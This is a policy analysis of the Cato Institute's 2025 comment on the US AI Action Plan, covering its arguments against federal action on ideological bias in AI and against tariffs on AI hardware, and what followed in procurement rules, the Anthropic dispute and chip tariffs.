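# The Cato Institute's 2025 filing on the US AI Action Plan

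## What the filing was, who wrote it and what it asked for

In March 2025 Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology researcher at the Cato Institute, wrote four pages of advice to the White House on artificial intelligence. Cato is a libertarian think tank in Washington that argues for free markets and a small federal government. The Trump administration was then drafting its AI Action Plan, which it published on 23 July 2025, and had asked the public what the plan should include. Mittelsteadt asked the federal government not to police ideological bias in AI, meaning a political or moral slant in what a model produces. He also asked it to rethink tariffs because they raise the cost of building AI. Cato published the filing as *Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information*.

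### The request for information

President Trump ordered the plan in Executive Order 14179, which he signed on 23 January 2025. According to the Federal Register (2025), he gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser 180 days to draft it, so it was due by 22 July. The aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump also wrote in the opening section that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Mittelsteadt was therefore advising against federal action on a goal that the president had put in the order. He quoted Vice President JD Vance making a similar promise in Paris in February but did not mention the order.

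A request for information (RFI) is a notice in which a US agency asks the public for views, without committing itself to any action. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, issued one for the plan on 6 February on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The Federal Register's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited comments on "any relevant AI policy topic" and listed about twenty, including chips, data centres, energy, intellectual property, workforce training and export controls. Anyone could respond until the end of 15 March. Each person or institution could send only one response, of up to 15 pages, and OSTP encouraged respondents to propose concrete actions.

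OSTP promised only to consider the comments. When agencies make binding rules, they must answer significant public objections, and a court can strike down a rule if they do not. Nobody could sue over a neglected comment on the Action Plan, because the plan has no legal force of its own and Trump's order disclaims any right that a court could enforce.

A comment could still show the plan's drafters a new argument or figure. Lynne Parker, OSTP's principal deputy director, said in the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the office looked forward to "incorporating the public's comments and innovative ideas". In a later notice in the Federal Register (2025), NITRD said it would also consider the responses when it updated the government's strategic plan for AI research.

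Every respondent had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the contents "without attribution". The plan's drafters therefore did not have to cite any comment they used, and a similarity between the plan and a comment is weak evidence that one came from the other.

The filing was one of 10,068 responses that NITRD counted after removing duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard working paper, dates their release to 24 April. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the full set. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) attributed 9,313 responses, about 93%, to individuals. More than 90% of those were very short, negative in tone and without policy substance, and around 95% concerned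 AI and copyright. IFP thought that the 721 responses from organisations were the most likely to contain policy ideas.

Mittelsteadt's choice of subjects looks unusual against that background. IFP found that think tanks tended to concentrate on security and export controls, and he wrote about neither. Some respondents wanted the opposite of what he wanted on trade, proposing "strategic tariffs" to speed up domestic chip production. Carvão and colleagues chose 45 responses for close reading, including 11 from academic bodies, advocacy groups and think tanks, but Cato's was not one of them.

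### Authorship and status

The Cato Institute's *New Cybersecurity and AI Scholar Joins Cato* (2025) announced Mittelsteadt's arrival on 20 February, about three weeks before comments were due. He had been an AI policy fellow at Syracuse Law School and at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and he holds master's degrees in public administration and cybersecurity. He has since left Cato, and the institute's *Matt Mittelsteadt* page describes him as a former fellow.

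His name is the only one on the filing. He wrote on Cato letterhead but in the first person singular ("I strongly urge the administration to reconsider restrictive tariffs"), and said at the outset that his comments did not represent the views of "any party or special interest group". This is standard Cato wording. Huddleston (2025) used almost the same words in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*, sent to the Justice Department and the National Economic Council that September. The wording distances the author from parties and lobbies but leaves open whether Cato as an institution holds the views. Other groups were more explicit. The Abundance Institute (2025), a nonprofit that promotes emerging technology, told OSTP that the views in its response were the authors' own and not necessarily the institute's. The document did come from Cato, but calling it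 "Cato's filing" is a little loose about whose opinion it is.

Jennifer Huddleston, Cato's senior fellow in technology policy, is not an author. Readers may connect her with the filing because she and Mittelsteadt discussed the finished plan in the Cato Podcast's *From Risk to Innovation* (2025). Huddleston and Hopp's *Comments in Response to Request for Information* (2025) addressed a House committee on data privacy, and Huddleston's September comment concerned state technology laws. No separate response to the Action Plan request is known from her or any other Cato scholar. OSTP's limit of one response per institution may be the reason, although the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, sent a general response and the R Street Institute's Cybersecurity and Emerging Threats Team (2025) sent another.

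It is unconfirmed whether the government's archive holds the filing. The archive can include a cover sheet for responses submitted through the web. The sheet for *Comments of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance* (Williams, 2025) gives the organisation, a tracking number and the date of receipt, 14 March. No cover sheet has surfaced for Mittelsteadt's filing. Cato's published copy also lacks the reuse statement that OSTP required in every response. Cato offers the text on its website under its usual Creative Commons licence, which requires anyone who reuses it to give credit.

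None of this shows that he failed to send it. He may have put the statement in a covering email or a slightly different version, and the timing fits, since his notes cite web pages he consulted on 13 March, two days before the deadline. But so far the only evidence that the filing reached OSTP is that Cato published it.

### The two recommendations

Mittelsteadt made what he called "two key points" on the first page. First, he advised the administration against efforts to combat bias, which he wrote "could stifle necessary industry experimentation and innovation". He wanted it to oppose "government-imposed ideological bias" instead, meaning a slant that a model takes on because a government demanded or rewarded it. Second, he argued that new tariffs work against the administration's declared goal of American leadership in AI. He wrote that the administration "is strongly encouraged to rethink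 the current tariff strategy" to avoid higher costs and supply shortages.

Mittelsteadt wanted the administration to refrain from imposing bias itself and to announce that it opposed government-imposed bias, in the hope that states, other countries and later administrations would take note. He did not say what form the announcement should take, name an agency that should act, draft a rule, or ask for a particular tariff rate or exemption, although OSTP had encouraged concrete proposals. "Rethink" could mean anything from a review to repeal. This makes it harder to judge how far the eventual plan met his requests than if he had asked, for instance, for funding for a particular laboratory.

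The argument about bias runs from page one to the middle of page two. Mittelsteadt argued that nobody can remove bias from AI completely, that federal pressure to try would slow developers down, and that a choice among competing models serves users better. The tariff argument takes up the rest of page two and most of page three, and covers raw materials, semiconductors, steel for data centres and power transformers. A four-sentence conclusion and the endnotes follow.

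Thirteen of the filing's seventeen notes are in the tariff section and cite government reports, trade statistics, industry estimates and news stories. The other four, on bias, cite Vance's speech and web pages from the AI companies xAI and Anthropic. Readers can therefore check the figures behind the tariff recommendation, but the recommendation on bias rests largely on Mittelsteadt's reasoning about how developers would behave.

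### Permissionless innovation and light-touch regulation

Free-market writing on technology often uses the phrase "permissionless innovation", and readers might expect to find it in the Cato filing. It is the view that governments should allow new technology by default and regulate it only once someone has shown harm. Adam Thierer, who did much to popularise the term, wrote in the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". He allowed for acting in advance where there is a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, but thought other problems could wait until they develop. He also conceded that many defenders use the phrase as shorthand for something milder, such as "don't rush to regulate".

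The opposing view is the precautionary principle. In *Permissionless Innovation*, a book from the Mercatus Center, Thierer describes it as the view that innovators must seek public officials' approval before they release anything. He expects this to bring fewer services, higher prices and slower growth.

Light-touch regulation means that a government relies on existing law and narrow rules instead of building a broad new regime for a technology. Juan Londono, a Cato policy analyst, wrote in the *Washington Examiner* that a light-touch administration need not "do nothing", but should avoid rigid rules that could smother a technology before people understand its benefits. The phrase was common in the responses to OSTP. Carvão and colleagues found broad support for light-touch regulation across the private sector, and they quote the venture capital firm True Ventures asking for it by name.

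Neither phrase appears in the filing. Mittelsteadt came closest in his final sentence, where he wrote that by avoiding both policies the administration could "fully embrace its commitment to unfettered innovation". The vocabulary was familiar at Cato; Huddleston described the American tradition as a "permissionless approach" in an interview with PYMNTS, a business news site. Mittelsteadt took a similar view in the filing. He credited the quick succession of new models to developers' freedom, and he wanted the plan to avoid "barriers to innovation".

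Mittelsteadt did not set out the doctrine, though. He did not say how much harm, and how well proven, would justify a restriction, which anyone arguing for permissionless innovation has to specify. He also did not say which existing laws would govern AI, as a case for light-touch regulation requires. His case against tariffs does not depend on a view of AI regulation. Someone who wanted strict licensing of AI developers could accept all of it, because a tax on imported steel makes a data centre more expensive whatever rules apply to the models inside.

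### What the filing leaves out

The filing leaves out most of the subjects on OSTP's list. Mittelsteadt wrote nothing about copyright, privacy, the safety testing of models or export controls on American chips. He also didn't discuss licensing AI developers, government purchasing of AI, or preemption (federal law overriding state law), which many companies were requesting. More surprisingly, he left out cybersecurity, which Cato had named alongside AI policy as his field when it announced his arrival.

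A keyword search of the filing could mislead, because several of the terms appear in other senses. The filing mentions states once, as governments that a federal stand against imposed bias might influence, and does not discuss their AI laws. The export restrictions it mentions are those that China and Canada imposed or threatened in retaliation for American tariffs. Testing appears as a cost that developers would bear if the federal government pressed them to curate what their models produce. A single sentence covers open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. It says they give consumers more choice, because users can pick a model close to their own values and compare its answers with those of others. The filing asks for no policy on open-source models. IFP counted 156 recommendations on open-source AI across all the responses, including calls to fund such models and to evaluate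 their risks.

OSTP's list of topics did not include ideological bias, tariffs or trade, so Mittelsteadt raised his two subjects under the invitation to address any relevant topic. Both concerned things the administration was doing or had promised to do. Much of the RFI's language was about burdens the previous administration had placed on AI companies, but Mittelsteadt warned the new administration about burdens it might add.

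Mittelsteadt's silence on the other subjects is not evidence of a position on them. He used only four of the fifteen pages available, and Cato scholars covered some of the subjects he left out elsewhere. Huddleston wrote on state laws and privacy, and in June 2025 Mittelsteadt published a piece on the safety risks of a patchwork of AI rules. Those writings are evidence of what he and his colleagues thought, but they were not part of his advice to OSTP in March.

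## The argument against federal action on ideological bias

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance promised that the administration would keep American AI systems "free from ideological bias" and would never let them restrict citizens' right to free speech. Mittelsteadt began his argument with this pledge, writing that whatever the intentions behind it, federal attempts to influence bias would be impractical and hold back innovation.

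Part of his case was technical. A language model picks each word from a range of likely ones, so it can give different answers to the same question. It also learns from more text than anyone could vet. Developers can shift a model's tendencies, he wrote, but "completely eliminating bias remains impossible", and exhaustive testing would cost too much. He noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tells users in its terms of service to expect some offensive or inaccurate answers. If the leading companies struggle to control their own models, he argued, federal officials would do worse.

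He also expected federal pressure to slow the industry. Developers would have to test more, build costly safeguards and keep monitoring their models for compliance, and foreign competitors would not. He pointed to recent releases to show what the country might lose. OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with o1, and within months Anthropic and xAI had released Claude 3.7 and Grok-3. Google released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and OpenAI followed six weeks later with its own.

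Mittelsteadt proposed relying on competition instead. Companies differ in their politics and philosophies, so users can choose a model that suits them, and open-source models give them more options. He wanted the federal government to object only when the bias came from a government.

### Testing the argument

Some bias will remain in any model, but developers can reduce it. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered political questions. Respondents saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models, and saw less of it when the researchers told a model to be neutral. That November, Anthropic gave several companies' models matching requests from the left and the right. It scored two of its own Claude models at 94% and 95% for even-handedness, and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%.

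These results count against the claim that efforts to influence bias are impractical. Adding an instruction to a model takes very little effort. However, a company's evaluation of its own product deserves some suspicion, and a slant that readers perceive is not necessarily an error. The results also don't show that officials could write a good rule, which is a separate and harder problem.

The release dates prove less than Mittelsteadt wanted. They show that companies moved fast when no federal rule on ideology applied to them. To show how much a rule would slow them, he needed an estimate of compliance costs or a comparison with an industry that has such rules, and he gave neither. (The gap between the two Deep Research tools was also closer to seven and a half weeks, from 11 December 2024 to 2 February 2025, though this hardly affects his point.)

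He attributed the pace to laboratories being free to work on model design, "not ideological content", but his own examples of consumer choice suggest that laboratories already work on content. He wrote that the UN's declaration of human rights guides Anthropic's models, and cited the constitution that the company published in May 2023. Anthropic wrote this list of principles to train Claude, which is work on content. The list also drew on other sources, including Apple's terms of service, and Anthropic replaced it in January 2026. As evidence that xAI takes a more conservative approach, he cited the phrase "Reasoning from First Principles" on its website, but the phrase has no obvious political meaning.

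Google's Gemini would have been a better example of market discipline. In February 2024 it produced images of racially diverse Founding Fathers and Vikings, and Google suspended the feature within weeks of launching it, after public ridicule and without any federal order. But competition mainly helps people who choose their own model. Someone who asks a federal benefits office's chatbot a question gets whichever model the agency bought.

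### The Action Plan and the "woke AI" order

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, takes two positions that are hard to reconcile. It says that developers must build AI with free expression in mind and that government policy must not "interfere with that objective", which is consistent with Mittelsteadt's view. It also recommends that the government contract only with frontier language model developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". This is a procurement condition, which a company must meet to sell to the government.

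The AI Action Plan made two other recommendations under the same heading. One was to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Supporters can say this removes an earlier administration's nudge, and critics can say it adds one in the other direction. The other recommendation was to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. This is the closest the plan comes to the stand against government-imposed bias that Mittelsteadt had requested, although it is directed at a foreign government.

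Trump turned the procurement recommendation into an instruction the same day. Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises accuracy and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate its answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

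DEI is the only dogma Trump named in his order. He defined it to include distorting facts about race or sex, which would fail any test of accuracy, but also "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Read literally, the order could be violated by a model that discusses those concepts accurately. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice. A neutrality rule that names only one side's errors could itself bias models toward the other side.

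The order does contain limits. Trump wrote that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work when companies sell them to private customers. He told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to allow for technical limitations and let vendors comply in different ways. A vendor can meet the duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke its terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays to remove the model.

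### From the order to contract terms

OMB issued its guidance about three weeks after the 120-day deadline. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), dated 11 December, requires agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

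The minimum burden on vendors is light. An agency must request an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, user guides and a way for users to send feedback, which can be a general inbox. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. It may ask whether a vendor has modified the model to comply with rules from any non-federal government, which would reveal slants imposed by states or foreign governments. OMB exempted national security systems, though it encouraged them to follow the guidance, and did not require agencies to apply the guidance to models they obtain under free open-source licences. OMB left out the words "such as DEI" when it restated the neutrality principle.

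Hickok (2026) objected in *Lawfare*, an online law and security journal, that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Mittelsteadt had feared heavy compliance work, but vendors facing only the minimum requests had little to do.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, went further. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) dates the agency's first draft clause to 6 March 2026 and a revision to 17 June. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), restored the reference to DEI. Contractors would have had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles, continuously improve their detection of bias and give the government tools to run its own automated tests.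 GSA would not have had to show them those tests, so a vendor could have failed an assessment of its ideology without seeing the questions.

Contractors objected strongly. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, counted more than 75 comments on the June version. Palantir, a data analytics company that offers other firms' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for a third party's probabilistic system. A contractors' coalition said its members could not, as a general matter, "guarantee model neutrality". Companies with contracts at stake are now making an argument close to Mittelsteadt's technical one.

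GSA dropped most of the disputed language in the autumn. It replaced the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" with a requirement that contractors use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). GSA also capped what a contractor pays for removing a model at 25% of the affected order. But the government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that makes their models' outputs materially more biased.

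The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature. GSA planned to add it to its standing supply contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its normal purchasing rules before it completes formal rulemaking. That rulemaking was still to come on 27 November, when Zava described the clause in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026).

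Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the changes with "Hallelujah". She told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, that they reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". GSA could not drop the requirement entirely because Trump's order still binds agencies. Contractors must still supply documents tied to the unbiased AI principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could use "unsolicited ideological content" as code for views they dislike.

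### A buyer's choice or a rule for everyone

Mittelsteadt criticised the procurement condition in a statement the Cato Institute released on the day the plan came out. He praised the plan's emphasis on innovation and open-source models but called the use of purchasing power to shape ideological bias its "biggest error". He said that objectivity is philosophically elusive and that technical efforts to contain perceived bias "have yet to work". He also argued, though the filing had not, that if the policy succeeded in shaping American models, foreign customers would go elsewhere because they would not want models shaped by another government.

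The best defence of the condition is that the government is acting as a customer. Every buyer sets requirements, and an agency that uses a model to inform the public has good reason to want accurate answers without partisan bias. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract and sell the same model to other customers. Mittelsteadt's own preferred remedy depends on buyers choosing according to their values, and he did not explain in the filing why a public agency should be an exception.

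One answer is that the government's choice can affect what other customers get. Training a separate model for federal use is expensive, so a developer might change the version it sells to everyone. Trump's order encourages this by requiring that models be "developed in accordance with" the principles, which covers training. At the signing he also urged all American companies, though without legal force, to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

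A vendor may also be able to comply by using a special system prompt for government users and leaving its commercial product unchanged. Foreign customers would then notice no difference, and the objection about competitiveness would be much weaker. Mittelsteadt offered no evidence about which course companies would take.

In late 2026, the condition was a narrower and milder version of the regulation the filing warned about. It creates the kinds of work Mittelsteadt listed, including testing, documentation and monitoring, but only for companies that want federal business, and GSA now asks for reasonable efforts instead of guaranteed neutrality. Contractors complained mainly about liability and control over other companies' models, while Mittelsteadt had worried most about slower releases.

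His warning about government-imposed bias has held up better. The government is rewarding models for having a particular character, and officials decide whether a model has it. The result might be neutral if they judged all slants evenly, but Trump named only DEI in the order, and the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" gives later officials of either party a lot of discretion.

### The 2026 framework and the Anthropic dispute

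In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a National Policy Framework for AI, a set of legislative recommendations that also covers state law. The Cato Institute's response quoted the framework's two recommendations on speech. The first is that Congress should stop the federal government from "coercing technology providers, including AI providers, to ban, compel, or alter content" for partisan or ideological reasons. The second is that Congress should give Americans a way to seek redress when an agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or dictate the information it provides.

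The framework's proposal is similar to Mittelsteadt's request a year earlier, but stronger. He had asked the administration to make clear that it opposed government-imposed bias, and the framework proposes a legal prohibition and a remedy. The prohibition could apply to the "woke AI" order, depending on whether a condition of sale counts as coercion and whether an official demand for neutrality counts as an ideological agenda.

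Cato's scholars doubted that the administration meant it, largely because of its treatment of Anthropic. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and demanded agreement within three days. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

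GSA issued its first draft clause on the day of that removal order. The clause would have licensed AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred them from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. These draft terms for civilian agencies resembled the Pentagon's demand.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War concerned permitted uses of Claude and had little to do with political slant. It bears on the filing because the department went further than declining to buy and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* says the designation forbids federal contractors from working with Anthropic "in any capacity". Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes a narrower restriction, on defence contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon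 work. Even the narrower restriction limits other companies' choices, which the argument about a buyer's freedom does not justify by itself. The department argued that Claude posed a security risk inside its systems.

Cato joined one brief supporting Anthropic in the spring and a second in June, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Thomas Berry, who directs Cato's constitutional studies centre, argued in a Cato Institute post that the Pentagon punished Anthropic because the company "refused to change its algorithm and jettison its guidelines". He considered this retaliation against speech that the First Amendment protects.

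The courts have split on the designations, ruling on separate legal grounds. In *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, Kelley (2026) reported in August that a federal judge in California had found one designation was "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to the summary in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear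 the case.

The Cato Institute's response to the framework supported protection against government coercion but saw "apparent hypocrisy" in the proposal, citing the Anthropic dispute and the administration's use of regulators to influence private speech. It questioned whether the administration wanted the protections "to have teeth". As of early December 2026, no federal law is known to have enacted either recommendation. Anthropic has had to rely on the Constitution and existing limits on the department's authority.

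## The argument against tariffs on what AI is built from

A tariff is a tax that importers pay on foreign goods. By the time Mittelsteadt finished the filing in March 2025, Trump had put new tariffs on goods from China, Canada and Mexico, restored a 25% tariff on all imported steel and threatened one on semiconductors. Mittelsteadt warned that these tariffs would undercut an AI investment boom the administration welcomed. American companies had promised to invest more than $1 trillion over four years, he wrote, and tariffs would reduce what that money could buy.

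### From import taxes to stalled data centres

His simplest argument was about materials that the United States does not produce. His two examples were gallium arsenide, a compound that chipmakers use in some high-speed components, and tantalum, a metal he called vital to Nvidia's AI processors. A tariff normally helps domestic producers by making foreign goods more expensive. If there are no domestic producers and little prospect of any, buyers pay the tax without any domestic industry benefiting.

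Tariffs on chips and steel could encourage American companies to make more of both, but Mittelsteadt objected that they would also make data centres more expensive. He cited one estimate that the 2018-19 tariffs on Chinese goods raised semiconductor prices by 3-4%, and another that they cost the technology sector $32 billion. He wrote that steel is the main component of the buildings that house the servers, and that facilities account for about 23% of a data centre's construction cost.

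Mittelsteadt worried most about power transformers. Developers can absorb higher steel prices, but they cannot connect a new data centre to the grid without transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. Buyers were waiting 120 to 210 weeks, or roughly two to four years, and American factories met only 20% of demand. He wrote that Canada, Mexico and China supplied most of the country's transformers, and all three faced new tariffs. China had already retaliated by restricting exports of some minerals, and Canada was threatening to limit oil, minerals and electricity. If they restricted transformer exports too, he argued, construction could halt.

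### Checking the figures

Several of these figures measure something slightly different from what Mittelsteadt used them to show. The $1 trillion comes from a Bloomberg story whose headline refers to "US investment" by technology companies, a broader category than AI investment. Apple's $500 billion pledge, a large part of the total, also covered offices and television production.

He wrote that the United States had not produced gallium arsenide since 1985 because of Clean Air Act restrictions. That date almost certainly applies to arsenic. The US Geological Survey reports no American production of arsenic trioxide or primary arsenic metal since 1985, while companies such as Qorvo and Skyworks still make gallium arsenide chips in American factories. The mistake barely weakens his argument, because the country depends on imports for both gallium and arsenic. But his claim that tariffs "cannot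 incentivize" production is too strong. Refiners can recover gallium as a by-product of aluminium and zinc, and some might do so if the price were high enough.

The 1959 date for tantalum refers to mining. American companies still refine imported tantalum, so a tariff on ore would hurt them and a tariff on the finished metal would protect them.

The 3-4% rise in chip prices comes from the US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency. Its economists also estimated that the tariffs increased American production in the most affected industries, a benefit that Mittelsteadt left out. The $32 billion comes from a paper for the Consumer Technology Association, whose members paid the tariffs. It covers several years of duties on consumer products, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a data centre. It also measures tax payments, which went to the government.

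Mittelsteadt's transformer figures need the most correction. He supported his claim about Canada, Mexico and China with World Bank trade data under product code 850490, which covers parts of transformers and of related equipment such as power converters. Whole transformers have other codes. *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), from the Climate Leadership Council, a policy group that studies energy and trade, used those codes and found that Mexico supplied 34% of imports by value in the year to July 2026, by far the largest share. It also counts South Korea, which Mittelsteadt did not mention, among the largest suppliers.

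The 20% figure for domestic supply fits large power transformers, of which the US imports about 80%, but it imports only about half of its distribution transformers, the smaller units nearer to customers. A later estimate supports his waiting times. The Climate Leadership Council put the average in November 2026 at 2.5 years, or about 130 weeks.

### How much steel adds to the bill

Mittelsteadt's 23% figure allows a rough upper limit on how much a steel tariff would raise the price of a data centre, though he did not calculate the effect himself. If construction costs $1 billion, the facility accounts for $230 million. If the facility consisted entirely of imported steel and suppliers passed on all of a 25% tariff, the builder would pay another $57.5 million, or 5.75% more for the project.

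The real increase would be much smaller, because a facility also needs concrete, labour and other materials. If, for illustration, steel made up a fifth of the facility's cost, the tariff would add $11.5 million, or 1.15%. Most steel sold in the United States is domestic and not subject to the duty, although American mills can raise their prices when imports become more expensive. Trump doubled the steel duty to 50% in June 2025, which raises the two results to 11.5% and 2.3%.

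Mittelsteadt was right that tariffs on ordinary commodities affect AI, but a tariff on chips or servers would cost a developer many times more than one on steel. A projection in CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) treats a 25% tariff on semiconductors and servers as a 15.6% tax on data centre construction, which implies that the taxed equipment makes up about 62% of the total cost. Construction guides like the one Mittelsteadt used usually leave out the servers, so the facility's share of the total cost is probably well below 23%.

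### The Action Plan's approach to chips and construction

Mittelsteadt had asked the administration to rethink tariffs because of their cost, but the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) offers no relief from them. The plan mentions tariffs only once, in a passage about export controls. It says that if allies do not adopt American controls, or if they sell what American companies may not, the United States should use tools such as "secondary tariffs", which punish a country for its dealings with a third one. The phrase appears in the text introducing the recommendations, not in the list of actions for agencies.

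The AI Action Plan does aim for the cheaper and faster construction he wanted, but by easing regulation. It recommends exempting routine data centre work from detailed environmental review, extending a fast-track permitting process to all eligible data centre projects and opening federal land to developers. Its recommendations on the electricity grid cover power lines, generation and peak demand, but not the shortage of transformers.

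The plan's aim was to "bring semiconductor manufacturing back to U.S. soil", and it relies on the CHIPS program, which subsidises chip factories under a 2022 law. Under the plan, the Commerce Department should seek a strong return for taxpayers, drop policy requirements unrelated to chipmaking and cut regulations that slow the factories down. Subsidies and lighter rules can encourage domestic production without taxing the companies that buy chips, so this part of the plan is compatible with the filing.

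Another recommendation in the AI Action Plan is harder to reconcile with Cato's argument against tariffs. The plan calls for a domestic AI computing stack "built on American products" and for energy and telecommunications infrastructure free of technology from foreign adversaries. This would narrow the choice of suppliers even if every tariff were removed.

### Tariffs on AI hardware since the filing

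Trump announced tariffs on most imports on 2 April 2025, less than three weeks after the deadline for comments. He exempted semiconductors and certain minerals that are not available in the United States, and nine days later he exempted computers and servers too. These exemptions addressed two of Mittelsteadt's concerns, though nothing connects them to his filing. The Action Plan, released more than three months later, did not mention them.

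Trump next acted on chips under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips, and on products that contain them, from 15 January 2026. The duty covers two narrow bands of performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The lower band covers chips that score between 14,000 and 17,500 and have memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second.

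Nvidia's H200 falls inside that band. It can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips score too high for either band, so the duty doesn't apply to them. It therefore makes more sense as a charge on exports than as protection for American chipmakers. In December 2025 Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China if the government received 25% of the proceeds. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the targets as products "not intended for use in the United States".

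Trump also exempted chips for American data centres, research, startups and several other uses. A data centre qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so a smaller commercial site would need another exemption. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reported that importers brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the country in the first half of 2026 without paying any meaningful amount of the duty.

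The exemption may not last. Trump told the commerce secretary to report by 1 July on the market for data centre chips so he could decide whether to change the tariff. According to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, the report was still unpublished in late August, which left developers planning around "an assumption rather than a settled rule". Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relayed a report that officials might scrap the exemption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

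In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency powers law Trump had used for his April 2025 tariffs does not authorise tariffs. The ruling did not affect the steel and chip duties, which rest on Section 232. *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) reports that federal courts cut back the tariff programme twice during the year. The administration is now rebuilding it under other laws.

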